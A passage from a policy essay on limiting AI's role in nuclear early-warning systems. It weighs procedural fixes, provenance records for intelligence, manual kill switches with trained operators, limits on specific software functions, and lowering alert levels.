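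The easiest fix is sometimes a change of procedure. After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its communication lines, which removed one source of danger without requiring a better detector. Adding an independent second sensor can also prevent far more false alarms than a software filter can.

But a second sensor can mean a new radar or a fleet of satellites, which costs far more than a filter. Commanders can also argue that their new satellites will produce more data than people can read. So a fair comparison might often favour AI, and officials would then have chosen it after weighing the alternatives.

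### Disclosing AI in briefings

Shanahan proposes disclosing the use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, to address AI that enters through conventional systems. But once analysts use AI for nearly everything, a bare "AI-assisted" label will appear on nearly every page, and readers will learn very little from it.

Recording where each claim came from would be more useful. If two reports of a missile regiment moving both carried the same satellite image's reference number, an officer could see that they relied on the same piece of evidence. Intelligence agencies might object that this would expose their sources. A shared code number could reveal the duplication without identifying the satellite or agent, but agencies would have to agree on how to assign the codes.

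Disclosure also helps only if people have time to use it, and Shanahan warns that in a crisis nobody may have time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Staff would have to check the sources of routine assessments before a crisis. Software could flag duplicates during an alert, though that would add a little more automation.

### Keeping people able to take over

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, major technology companies promised what commentators described as a "kill switch" for AI systems whose risks became intolerable. Su and colleagues suggest that a shutdown mechanism could also serve as a fail-safe in the nuclear domain.

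Such a switch is useful only if officers can do the work without the AI. They would need the separate sensor displays and regular practice with them, which would guard against lock-in from lost skills and scrapped equipment. The Federation's proposed tests with tired operators could include some shifts with the AI turned off.

Commanders could object to paying for two ways of doing the same job. They might also worry that an enemy who gained access to the switch could disable warning just before an attack. A switch that worked only by hand inside the warning centre would reduce that danger.

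A harder objection is that officers working by hand might be too slow for launch on warning. But a command that cannot meet its deadline without the software already depends on it, and an exercise would let officials discover this before a real failure.

### Limiting particular functions

The Arms Control Association wants the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT to start negotiating a binding declaration on human control, along with best practices for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear and other military systems. Shanahan would accept outright bans where a review found the combined effects of AI dangerous enough.

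To slow creep, limits would have to cover tasks that come before the decision to launch. For example, a government could forbid software from hiding tracks from warning officers, or forbid any single model from processing both sensor data and political intelligence. If rivals agreed on such limits, each could have less fear that the other was automating faster.

Promises of human control are hard to verify because software doesn't show up in satellite images. Even if a government let foreign inspectors in, it could change the software after they left. It would also be reluctant to show a rival how its warning system might be fooled.

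Domestic limits avoid most of this problem. Congress's auditors examined NORAD's computers in detail after the false alarms, and auditors with the right clearances could check whether a filter hid tracks. Such audits would do little to reassure Russia or China, but much of the pressure for automation inside the Pentagon does not come from them. A limit is easiest to apply before other systems depend on the software, which is a reason to write it into the first contract.

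### Allowing more time

Governments could also lower alert levels to remove the deadline that makes fast software attractive. The NPT draft that called for human control would also have urged nuclear states to keep their weapons at the "lowest feasible levels of alert". The next draft dropped that language too, and called on them only to "explore voluntary measures".

Su and colleagues think the danger of basing a launch on faulty AI could give states a reason to discuss launch on warning, but they find that states seem to be growing more committed to such postures. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese officer, has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land, and some analysts think India is building a similar capability.

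Supporters of launch on warning would object, as Chambers and colleagues do, that the option to launch quickly discourages an attack. Verification is also a problem, because a country could secretly keep the ability to launch quickly or restore it in a crisis. But the United States could act without waiting for an agreement, as President Bush's 1991 stand-down showed, and its submarines could still retaliate if Russia cheated.

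Giving up launch on warning would weaken the case for tools that mainly save a minute. It would do less to slow purchases of software that filters false alarms or sorts intelligence, because crews would still have thousands of tracks to examine every month.
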